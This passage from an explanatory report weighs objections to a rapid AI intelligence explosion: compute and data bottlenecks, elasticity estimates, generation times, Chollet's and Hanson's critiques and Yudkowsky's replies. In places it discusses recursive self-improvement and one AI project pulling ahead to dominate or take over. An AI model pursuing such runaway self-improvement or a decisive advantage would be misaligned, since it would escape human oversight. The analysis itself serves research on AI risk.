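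*Rebooting the singularity* addresses this difference by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. Davidson and his co-author think the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, with better arguments for it and less compelling objections to it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a paper on the recent philosophical criticism, reaches a similar assessment. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

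This middle position fits the evidence on *r* fairly well. The estimates are too uncertain to support confidence in a long acceleration, but a short period of rapid progress does not require an *r* above 1. Forethought works through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and AI researchers cut the first doubling time to a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, but the software still becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. At the six-month doubling time Eth and Davidson estimated for 2025, the same improvement would have taken about two and a half years.

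## The objection that computing power, data and slow tasks hold research back

The calculation in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast within 17 months treats labour as the only input to research. But AI researchers also need chips, because they can seldom tell by thinking alone whether a new idea will work. They train one model with the change and another without it, and compare the results. Suppose a company's chips can complete 1,000 such experiments a month, and its staff already have enough ideas to keep the chips busy. Adding a million automated researchers would mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to run. The new researchers could choose experiments more cleverly and stop the hopeless ones early, but once every experiment was as informative as possible, progress would depend on how many the chips could run. If ideas also got harder to find, each advance would take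 more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the computing power that runs automated researchers from that needed for their experiments and for training the next model. If software alone drives an intelligence explosion, the total stays roughly fixed, so a company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas.

### Complements and substitutes

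Economists call two inputs complements if more of one achieves little without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers, and substitutes if a firm can largely make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a firm can replace one with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. The two inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is zero, the firm needs them in fixed proportions.

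A standard formula assumes that the elasticity is the same whatever the mix of inputs. With equal weights on computing power K and labour L, research output Y is:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With computing power fixed at 1 and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). Raising labour from 1 to 100 then raises output from 1 to about 1.98. More labour shrinks only the 0.5/L term, so output can never pass 2. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and the same increase in labour raises output to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

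| Labour (computing power fixed at 1) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is below 1, output has a ceiling, but that ceiling may be very high. An unlimited supply of researchers would only double the pace of progress at an elasticity of 0.5, but could raise it about thirtyfold at 0.83, which would be an explosion by most standards. A sceptic therefore has to show that the ceiling is low, as well as that labour and chips are complements.

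Because direct evidence is lacking, sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an argument by Epoch AI that uses a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. In the formula, that value would limit AI research to about five times its present pace. Other economic estimates imply limits between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

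Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide. The estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would multiply that ratio by thousands. They are based on the number of workers and leave out how clever or fast the workers are. They also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking machines might reorganise research within weeks. These are good reasons to distrust the factory estimates as a guide to AI research, but the elasticity for AI research is still unknown.

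### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then examined how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

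They tried two versions of the model. In the first, research depends on labour and the raw amount of computing power, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. In the second, research depends on labour and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

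The same records support opposite conclusions depending on whether one uses the price of computing or the price of a large experiment. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if it can replace labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Wages still fell as a share of spending, so the companies were not replacing these experiments with people.

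Whether software alone could sustain an explosion depends largely on which version is right. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition applies, and *r*, the returns to research effort, must be greater than 1. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, *r* must be greater than 2, because labour then contributes only half of each improvement in research effort. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since even a fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion. Their conditions are for growth without limit, though, and with an elasticity just below 1, progress could still speed up a great deal before the ceiling mattered.

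Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices in another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this drop changes the conclusion from substitutes to complements.

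### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, better software may not let a company run more of them. Suppose a new algorithm halves the computing power that a model needs. The company can run last year's experiments twice as often, but it can also train a better model with the same chips. If researchers learn only from experiments that use, say, 1% as much computing power as the largest run, and that run still uses as much as it did last year, the company can run no more useful experiments than before.

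Extrapolating from small experiments could ease the limit on computing power. Researchers already train several small models, plot how performance improves with size, and extend the line to predict how a much larger model will perform. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version. A company that can learn from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest run can do a thousand times as many as it could at full size. However, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change their conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. Automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to keep raising it.

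Some techniques also work only at large scale. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one researcher gave the example of training with human feedback. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on the smaller models might have abandoned a valuable idea.

The interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, multiplying research labour by 900. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. In the equal-weights formula, their range corresponds to elasticities from about 0.5 to 0.93. The comparison is rough, because in the scenario the supply of chips kept growing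 at its usual rate. The interviews also date from March 2024, and five people are a very small sample.

The same researchers described ways to learn more from each chip. Automated staff could watch every experiment continuously and catch subtle mistakes, including running a well-executed experiment that addresses the wrong question. One interviewee thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better might help a great deal. Another thought people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

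Other improvements need few or no large experiments. For example, researchers can write better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, or fine-tune an existing model for a particular job. Forethought argues that an explosion needs only one route that a shortage of computing power does not block, whereas the formula assumes that a bottleneck in any one part of research holds back the whole.

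Forethought's best argument against a very low elasticity is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If algorithmic progress depended strictly on such experiments, it should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.8, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade and could have made up for some of the shortage.

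Forethought guesses that the elasticity lies between about 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about ten times as productive, compared with 32 times at the upper end. The shortage of chips would therefore slow research most in the later stages of an explosion. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training computation 100,000-fold in under a year. Chan and colleagues think the evidence as a whole points towards a possible explosion, but they call the evidence on computing power mixed.

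### Tasks that resist automation

Human labour, like chips, can be a bottleneck in research. If machines do most of the work but a few essential tasks still need a human, those tasks may limit how fast research goes. Simple models leave this out because they add up all research labour as if it were interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that such models imply enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

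Tadepalli instead treats research as a large collection of complementary tasks. A fixed group of people can do all of them, while AI can do only some. AI progress feeds back into research by raising *capability*, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

Efficiency gains alone eventually stop speeding up research because the tasks still done by people limit its pace. How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks, with unlimited computing power, and people concentrate on the other 10%. If research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold, as with Thorstad's algorithm. With an elasticity of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses,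 extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work, and output could rise more than 360-fold.

Gains in capability alone can't sustain an acceleration either. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power as before for each one, a company has to spread the same computing power over more work. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more never has more than 10,000 researchers' worth of labour, however many tasks it automates. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs AI to become both more capable and more efficient, fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research.

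Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combines this trend with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He counts only the part of the trend that comes from better software. To estimate efficiency, he mainly uses the fall in the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance.

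He then compares each channel with the growth in research staff, which gives it a rate of return much like *r*. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough. Both are very uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs:

| Channels with returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
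| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. On these estimates, slow improvement in AI's efficiency is more likely to prevent an explosion than the few remaining human tasks that sceptics often point to. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress matters most, and published estimates of it differ about tenfold. The lowest he considers, 0.09 a year on a logarithmic scale, would on its own reduce the efficiency returns to about 0.1.

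His estimate for capability assumes, questionably, that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Choosing a research direction may take an experienced scientist only ten minutes, yet be among the last things that machines learn to do well. If such tasks are common, the time horizon overstates how quickly the human share is shrinking. The model also omits computing power for experiments, so its favourable results assume that the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu studied does not matter.

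### Limits on data

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data for training models is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided the shortage by having models generate attempts and learn from the successful ones. This method suits AI research fairly well because a machine can test many changes quickly. It is less suited to biology, where getting results often requires slow, noisy laboratory experiments.

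Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data could delay the automation of AI research, but argues that it would not prevent acceleration afterwards. Better software needs less data, as well as less computing power, to reach the same ability, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. The quality of the data is harder to maintain, because companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, and no human expert could demonstrate how to do research better than the best humans. There would also be no textbooks, tutorials or public code for techniques that machines had just invented, and current models need many examples to master a technique.

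Forethought expects these problems to lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If each doubling of software quality took 50% longer, the 17-month acceleration would take about 25 months, but each doubling would still be faster than the last. The argument fails if the proportional delay grows with each step, which might happen if good training data became harder to make as machines moved further beyond human ability. Forethought argues that machines could keep producing better data, for instance by thinking longer about each example, but it has no measurement of how the difficulty would change.

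### How long each generation takes

Even with plenty of chips and data, building a better system takes time. In his August 2026 paper for Forethought, Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the *generation time*. The usual equations leave it out, so in them each improvement immediately starts helping with the next. This is why they can predict infinitely good software at a definite date, a result mathematicians call a vertical asymptote.

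In Solomonoff's speed explosion, each generation takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. If each added the same amount of ability, however small, the total would head towards infinity by the end of that time. If the generations instead took 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4, with the nth taking 12/n months, they would still shrink towards zero, but their total length would grow without limit. Only a finite number could then finish by any given date, so ability would remain finite however large the gain from each one. Ability can therefore head towards infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite.

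In practice, a round of AI improvement often takes a long time. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods can bring a model to a given level of ability sooner. Some rounds take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites its own scaffolding, the software around its model. But Ord doubts that this alone could improve a system very much, because the model stays the same and scaffolding is only a small part of what makes a system good at research. At the other extreme, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

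Ord expects that if generation times fall to a minimum, growth will speed up for a while and then settle into a faster exponential. For example, suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, and the time to build one falls from a year to three months. Capability would go from doubling once a year to doubling four times a year, and stay at that rate. Growth could keep accelerating only if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last. This is possible, since a bigger and better research workforce might fit more improvements into each training run.

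Even so, an intelligence explosion doesn't require infinite growth. Ord himself says that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year and could be dangerous.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert, who trains language models, combined several of these objections in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026 to explain why he expected nearly linear progress.

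The first loss arises because machines can automate only narrow research. An AI agent can lower a model's error on a single test by trying thousands of small changes. But the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a better test score is not always more useful. According to Lambert, more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He remembers that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused similar excitement during his doctorate, but says it never changed his job.

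His second reason is that agents working in parallel interfere with one another. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and may manage 30 or 40, but he argues in Interconnects that few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also similar, so they tend to try the same solutions. He thinks the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments will ultimately limit progress. He expects company politics to slow progress too, though by less, because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

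The best reply is that much of this describes AI that has not yet reached the level of a skilled researcher. If machines matched the best researchers, they could combine ideas and set tasks for other machines, so people would not have to invent 300 assignments a day. The objection about narrow research would no longer apply, nor would the part of the second objection that depends on human supervision. Experiments would still take time, and duplicated work would still be a problem.

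Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes more exactly the limits that would remain. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work and combine their results. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because they would have to find, carry out and test the improvements in sequence.

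He thinks the outcome depends on how quickly the tools for working in parallel improve. If they keep up with the growth of the automated workforce, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology it is developing, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer. If they improve just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. The nearly linear progress Lambert expects would require even tighter limits, and he offers no estimate of them.

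Trammell also sees advantages that AI systems have over human teams. New copies of a system don't need years of training, and they can share code and experimental records immediately. Present copies think too much alike, but developers might eventually make them more varied than a human team. He expects these advantages to bring a large one-time gain in coordination, but the limits could return as the workforce keeps growing. To find these limits, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

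## The objection that a mind cannot go far by improving itself

In the economic models, better AI does more research, and the dispute is over how much chips, data and slow tasks limit that research. Some sceptics reject this premise. They think a mind achieves most of what it does through its culture and tools, or through knowledge spread across an economy, so improving the mind alone would change little. Others doubt that any mind could be much better than a human one.

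### Chollet's "brain in jar"

In 2017, François Chollet published an essay called "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered it almost sentence by sentence in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet was attacking the idea of a "seed AI", a machine slightly better than people at solving problems that would set off an explosion by designing its own successor. He objected that this treats intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without regard to its situation. He did not deny that machines would surpass people. He expected civilisation as a whole to build artificial brains more intelligent than any single person, though perhaps over centuries. His case has five main premises, and supposing that human-level AI already exists affects them differently:

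| Chollet's premise | If human-level AI existed |
|---|---|
| No intelligence is general. An octopus's is specialised for being an octopus, and a person's for being human. | Mostly lapses |
| A mind needs a suitable body, environment and upbringing. | Mostly lapses |
| Circumstances, not brains, limit what intelligent people achieve. | Still applies |
| Civilisation designs AI, and no single mind could do it alone. | Still applies |
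| Systems that improve themselves meet bottlenecks, so their progress is roughly linear. | Still applies |

The premises about specialisation and upbringing would also count against human-level AI, since a machine has no human body and no childhood. The other premises count only against an intelligence explosion.

Chollet supported the premise about specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row. If every possible sequence of flips is equally likely, the next flip is still as likely to be tails as heads, and no method predicts it better than chance. But the real world is more regular. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another head is 1,001 in 1,002, and the rule works equally well for a coin that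 favours tails. People are more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate, a pattern the rule cannot capture. The theorem is true, but some methods work on far more of the problems that actually arise, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people have the most general method possible.

Chollet pointed to feral children, who never acquire language, as evidence that minds depend on their upbringing. Yudkowsky replied that a species comes to rely on whatever its environment always supplies. Children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could do without them. This doesn't show that engineers couldn't build such a mind. He accepted that every mind needs some experience but saw no proof that it needs a great deal, or that gathering it would take three decades rather than three days.

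### Geniuses, chimpanzees and civilisation

Chollet argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

Yudkowsky's own reply was that people differ too little for the comparison to be good evidence. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to build on. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal, and even a genius has little that other people lack. Yudkowsky (2008) had already argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that the distance between Einstein and a "village idiot" is tiny compared with the distance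 from either to a chimpanzee. Someone who judged human abilities by those of the cleverest chimpanzees would wrongly conclude that no human could walk on the Moon. Similarly, the ordinary careers of most high-IQ people are poor evidence about a mind whose brain is a hundred times as large or ten thousand times as fast, because nobody has met such a person.

The chimpanzee comparison supports Yudkowsky's case less clearly than he suggests. As Chollet pointed out, a gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and perhaps fewer than 5,000 words. That person's brain was much like an astronaut's, and most of the difference between the two people is cultural. Better brains allowed humans to accumulate culture, but doing so took thousands of years. For AI, much depends on how quickly machines could build up their own equivalent of culture. They can at least copy what another machine has learned,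 whereas every child has to learn from scratch. Improving a mind's tools could also improve the mind. Chalmers listed an "extended mind", a brain embedded in ever more sophisticated surroundings, among the possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence.

Chollet also argued that a superhuman AI could not design something greater than itself, just as no single person can, because designing AI takes a civilisation. Yudkowsky answered that civilisation had put enormous effort into chess, and a single machine, Deep Blue, still beat the best human player. He also mentioned a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four strong players. These examples suggest that human minds combine rather badly, but they only partly answer Chollet, because one person can follow a whole chess game but can't master everything involved in making computer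 chips. A better answer is that an explosion doesn't require a lone machine, since millions of AIs that did research and shared their results would be more like a civilisation than a person.

The boldest claim in Chollet's essay was that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who had no extra laboratory equipment, and guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. Even the most cautious of the AI company researchers whom Forethought interviewed expected a huge increase in research labour to double the pace of progress. That estimate is incompatible with Chollet's claim, although a doubling would hardly be an intelligence explosion.

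### Whether science progresses in a straight line

Chollet regarded science as the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, because better science leads to better instruments and methods, which lead to better science. Yet he judged that physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he said that the growing number of published papers is not evidence of faster progress, because it mostly reflects how many people work in science.

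He went further and wrote that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, following the formula X(t+1) = X(t) × a with a greater than 1. Yudkowsky thought that world GDP obviously refuted this, and it does refute the general claim. But steady exponential growth is not an explosion, and the American economy has needed more and more research effort just to keep growing at the same rate.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science. He blamed the way people organise research and the years each new scientist spends learning what others already know, and he did not expect either problem to slow machines in the same way. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with other parts of Chollet's essay but thought that scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use earlier advances to make new ones, as when physicists run computer simulations. Neither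 side can prove its case, because there is no agreed unit of scientific progress. If Chollet is right about the past, his essay gives another example of ideas getting harder to find, but he did not estimate how quickly this happens.

### Thousands of small insights

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and works in private until it can enter and dominate most industries.

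The closest real example Hanson knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few people understood computers, the most powerful invention of the century, so well or so early. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

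Hanson doubted it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. He thought most tools need a few key ideas and also "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. A small team of AI minds, or a single one, would need such insights too.

Yudkowsky replied that some takeovers had succeeded, including the one by human brains. He thought they differed from Engelbart's project partly in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A computer mouse helped Engelbart's engineers, but their brains did most of the designing, and their brains did not change. An AI that improved the programs it thinks with would improve the designer itself. Hanson was not sure he understood the concept and did not see why AIs would accumulate more of an advantage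 than human teams with good tools.

Human evolution provides some support for Yudkowsky. Natural selection enlarges brains only while the benefits exceed the drawbacks. In his reply for MIRI, he noted that our ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, and inferred that additional brain had become more valuable, presumably because the "software" running on it was improving. This suggests that a modest change in the design of a mind can bring a large gain in ability. It is weaker evidence that one project would get far ahead of the others, because the gain went to a whole species whose members learned from one another. Those brains also did not redesign themselves, so their growth is not a test of the recursive part of his argument.

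### Gradual progress and shared progress

Hanson's argument is mainly about whether progress will be shared, not whether it will be gradual. He listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead. For example, a few crucial design choices widen the gap, while leaks of information and common standards narrow it. He observed that the advantages of farming and industry were shared much more widely than those of the first form of life, which seems to have eliminated every rival. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

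Progress can be gradual without being shared. If one company improved its systems by 10% a month and its rival by 5%, and neither learned from the other, the first would be about sixteen times as far along after five years. Sudden progress can be shared too, if every company copies every advance within days. That would be an intelligence explosion in this report's sense, although no single project would take over the world.

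Still, the two are connected, because faster progress makes a given head start more valuable. A company three months ahead of its rivals has systems about 19% more capable than theirs if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. The gap would stay small only if rivals also became faster at copying.

Secrecy can make gradual progress look sudden. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave the example of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind had made incremental progress internally, but it looked instantaneous to the public on the day Lee lost.

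The strength of Hanson's argument as an objection to an explosion depends on where the small insights come from. A million AIs doing research could supply many of them, much as his community of toolmakers does. They would find it harder to supply what people learn by using a product in thousands of workplaces, and if AI research needs much of that knowledge, the need for it would slow progress.

A recent conversation between two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, shows how far this debate has moved. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected. Erdil is the more sceptical, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, yet he still gives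 about a 20% chance of an explosion within little more than two years.

### Whether people are near the limit

Chollet has since argued for a limit on intelligence itself. In a post apparently from the spring of 2026, he wrote that increasing intelligence is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, further improvements are marginal. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* reproduces the post and disputes it.

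Chollet now treats intelligence as a conversion ratio, which measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations. His view in 2017 was quite different: he claimed that general intelligence does not exist. He had begun to change course by the time he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), where he called for a definition that would let researchers compare AI systems with one another and with people.

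Efficiency may well have a maximum, but the objection depends on how close people are to it. If people reach 80% of the maximum, a machine could be at most 25% more efficient than they are, but if they reach only 1%, it could be 100 times as efficient. Nobody has measured how close they are. Towell interprets Chollet as believing that people are already close to the maximum and can mostly match machines' speed and memory with tools such as notebooks and databases.

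Towell objects that a notebook can hold 500 variables, but a person can still think about only around seven of them at once. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of thousands of their parts. Scientists had worked on this problem for decades. Chollet could count AlphaFold as one more human tool, but if tools can do the part of the thinking that people cannot, we can infer little from a limit on human efficiency about how far research can go. Towell also turns the no free lunch theorem against Chollet. If no method is best at every problem, human minds can be nearly optimal only for certain problems, presumably those our ancestors faced.

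Towell accepted one piece of evidence for Chollet's view, that people did much better than machines on the ARC puzzles. That evidence is now weaker, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3. It is evidently possible to do better than the median tester. The machine had an advantage, however, because it had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its run on the standard setup also cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize.

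Chalmers argued more generally that, because human intelligence is recent, it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Unlike engineers, evolution can use only designs that it can reach through a series of small, useful steps, which is why, as Yudkowsky noted, no animal has steel bones or wheels.

A subtler possibility is that people are at a local maximum, where every small change to their design makes it worse even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thought this unlikely because a mind can vary in so many ways. If each of 20 independent kinds of change had an even chance of being a dead end, all 20 would be dead ends only about once in a million cases. Real changes are not independent, so the actual odds are less extreme. Chalmers added that designers can also make large changes, by noticing a promising design quite different from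 the current one and going straight to it.

Any given amount of computing power must limit how intelligent a program can be. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point to Patel in a conversation transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, saying that one of the programs a fixed amount of computation can run is the smartest. More computing power would raise the limit, and nobody knows how far above human intelligence it lies.

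Individual tasks have limits too. In a forum discussion of *Why I'm sceptical of foom*, one participant argued that perfect chess players would always draw with one another, so chess ratings cannot rise forever. Another asked whether any program could beat an average player who started with two extra queens, since even perfect play might not overcome a large enough disadvantage. But chess programs passed the best human players while still far from perfect, so the limit on a task can be well above human ability.

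### The limit of imitation

Machines might also stall at human level because they learn from human work. In "Future of AI", a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a deep learning model as a curve fitted to a large dataset, and says it serves as a kind of database. Training fixes the database's contents, and afterwards the model can only retrieve them. If people wrote everything in the database, it is hard to see how the model could go far beyond them.

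Training a model to imitate people penalises superhuman answers. Suppose engineers train a chess program to predict the moves of average players. In a position where most such players blunder, the program scores best by predicting the blunder, and a brilliant move counts as an error.

But a model that imitates people can outperform each of them. Suppose 11 experts each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right about 92% of the time, so a model that learned to give the most common answer would be more accurate than any of the experts. It would have no advantage on questions where the experts all make the same mistake, or on questions that none of them can answer.

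A model can also learn from checkable results. A program marks the model's attempts without needing an example of a correct human answer, and training makes the successful methods more likely. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time, and the model can learn from it. After enough training, it may solve problems that were previously far beyond it. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from, so this method needs difficult problems that the model can occasionally solve.

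### AlphaGo Zero and the mathematics of 2026

The game of Go provided an early test of this objection. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules and played against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations found better moves. The network then learned to suggest those moves and to predict the winner, which made the next search stronger. Within three days, AlphaGo Zero played far better than any person.

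AlphaGo Zero was strong evidence against two of the objections. People had studied Go for centuries but were nowhere near the best possible play. The program also needed none of the culture that human masters absorb from teachers and old games. Given that a machine could surpass all human knowledge of Go in this way, Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general one couldn't surpass people at reasoning and scientific research.

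That was a large step to take in 2017. Go has fixed rules, a definite winner and games that a computer can play quickly, while a scientist may wait months for an ambiguous result. AlphaGo Zero's feedback loop was also narrow. Better play led to better training games, but the program could not improve its own learning method or design a successor. Yudkowsky himself said that AlphaGo Zero involved nothing he would remotely consider a seed AI.

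Machines' progress in mathematics has since narrowed the gap between Go and science. Mathematicians choose their own concepts and have no fixed list of moves, though a computer can still check a formal proof. Chollet wrote in 2017 that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, and that even people with exceptionally high IQs did not solve major outstanding problems. Machines now solve such problems; OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1930s. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models began by learning from human writing, so imitation evidently did not limit them to the level of the people they learned from.

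The columnist Gautam Mukunda accepts the Navier–Stokes result but doubts that such progress will continue at the same rate. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), he argues that the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. The mathematical results do not refute him, because they show that AI can surpass the best human mathematicians but not how much further it can go. They also do not amount to a feedback loop, because a proof about fluid flow does not make the model that found it better at designing AI. A machine could therefore surpass every mathematician and still depend on people to build its successor.

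## How deep learning changed the arguments about an explosion

Many early writers on the intelligence explosion expected a machine to build its successor by editing its own program. Deep learning produced a different kind of machine. Besides affecting the objections to human-level AI, this changed what has to improve for an explosion to happen, and perhaps also how capable machines must be before one can start.

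### From self-rewriting programs to research companies

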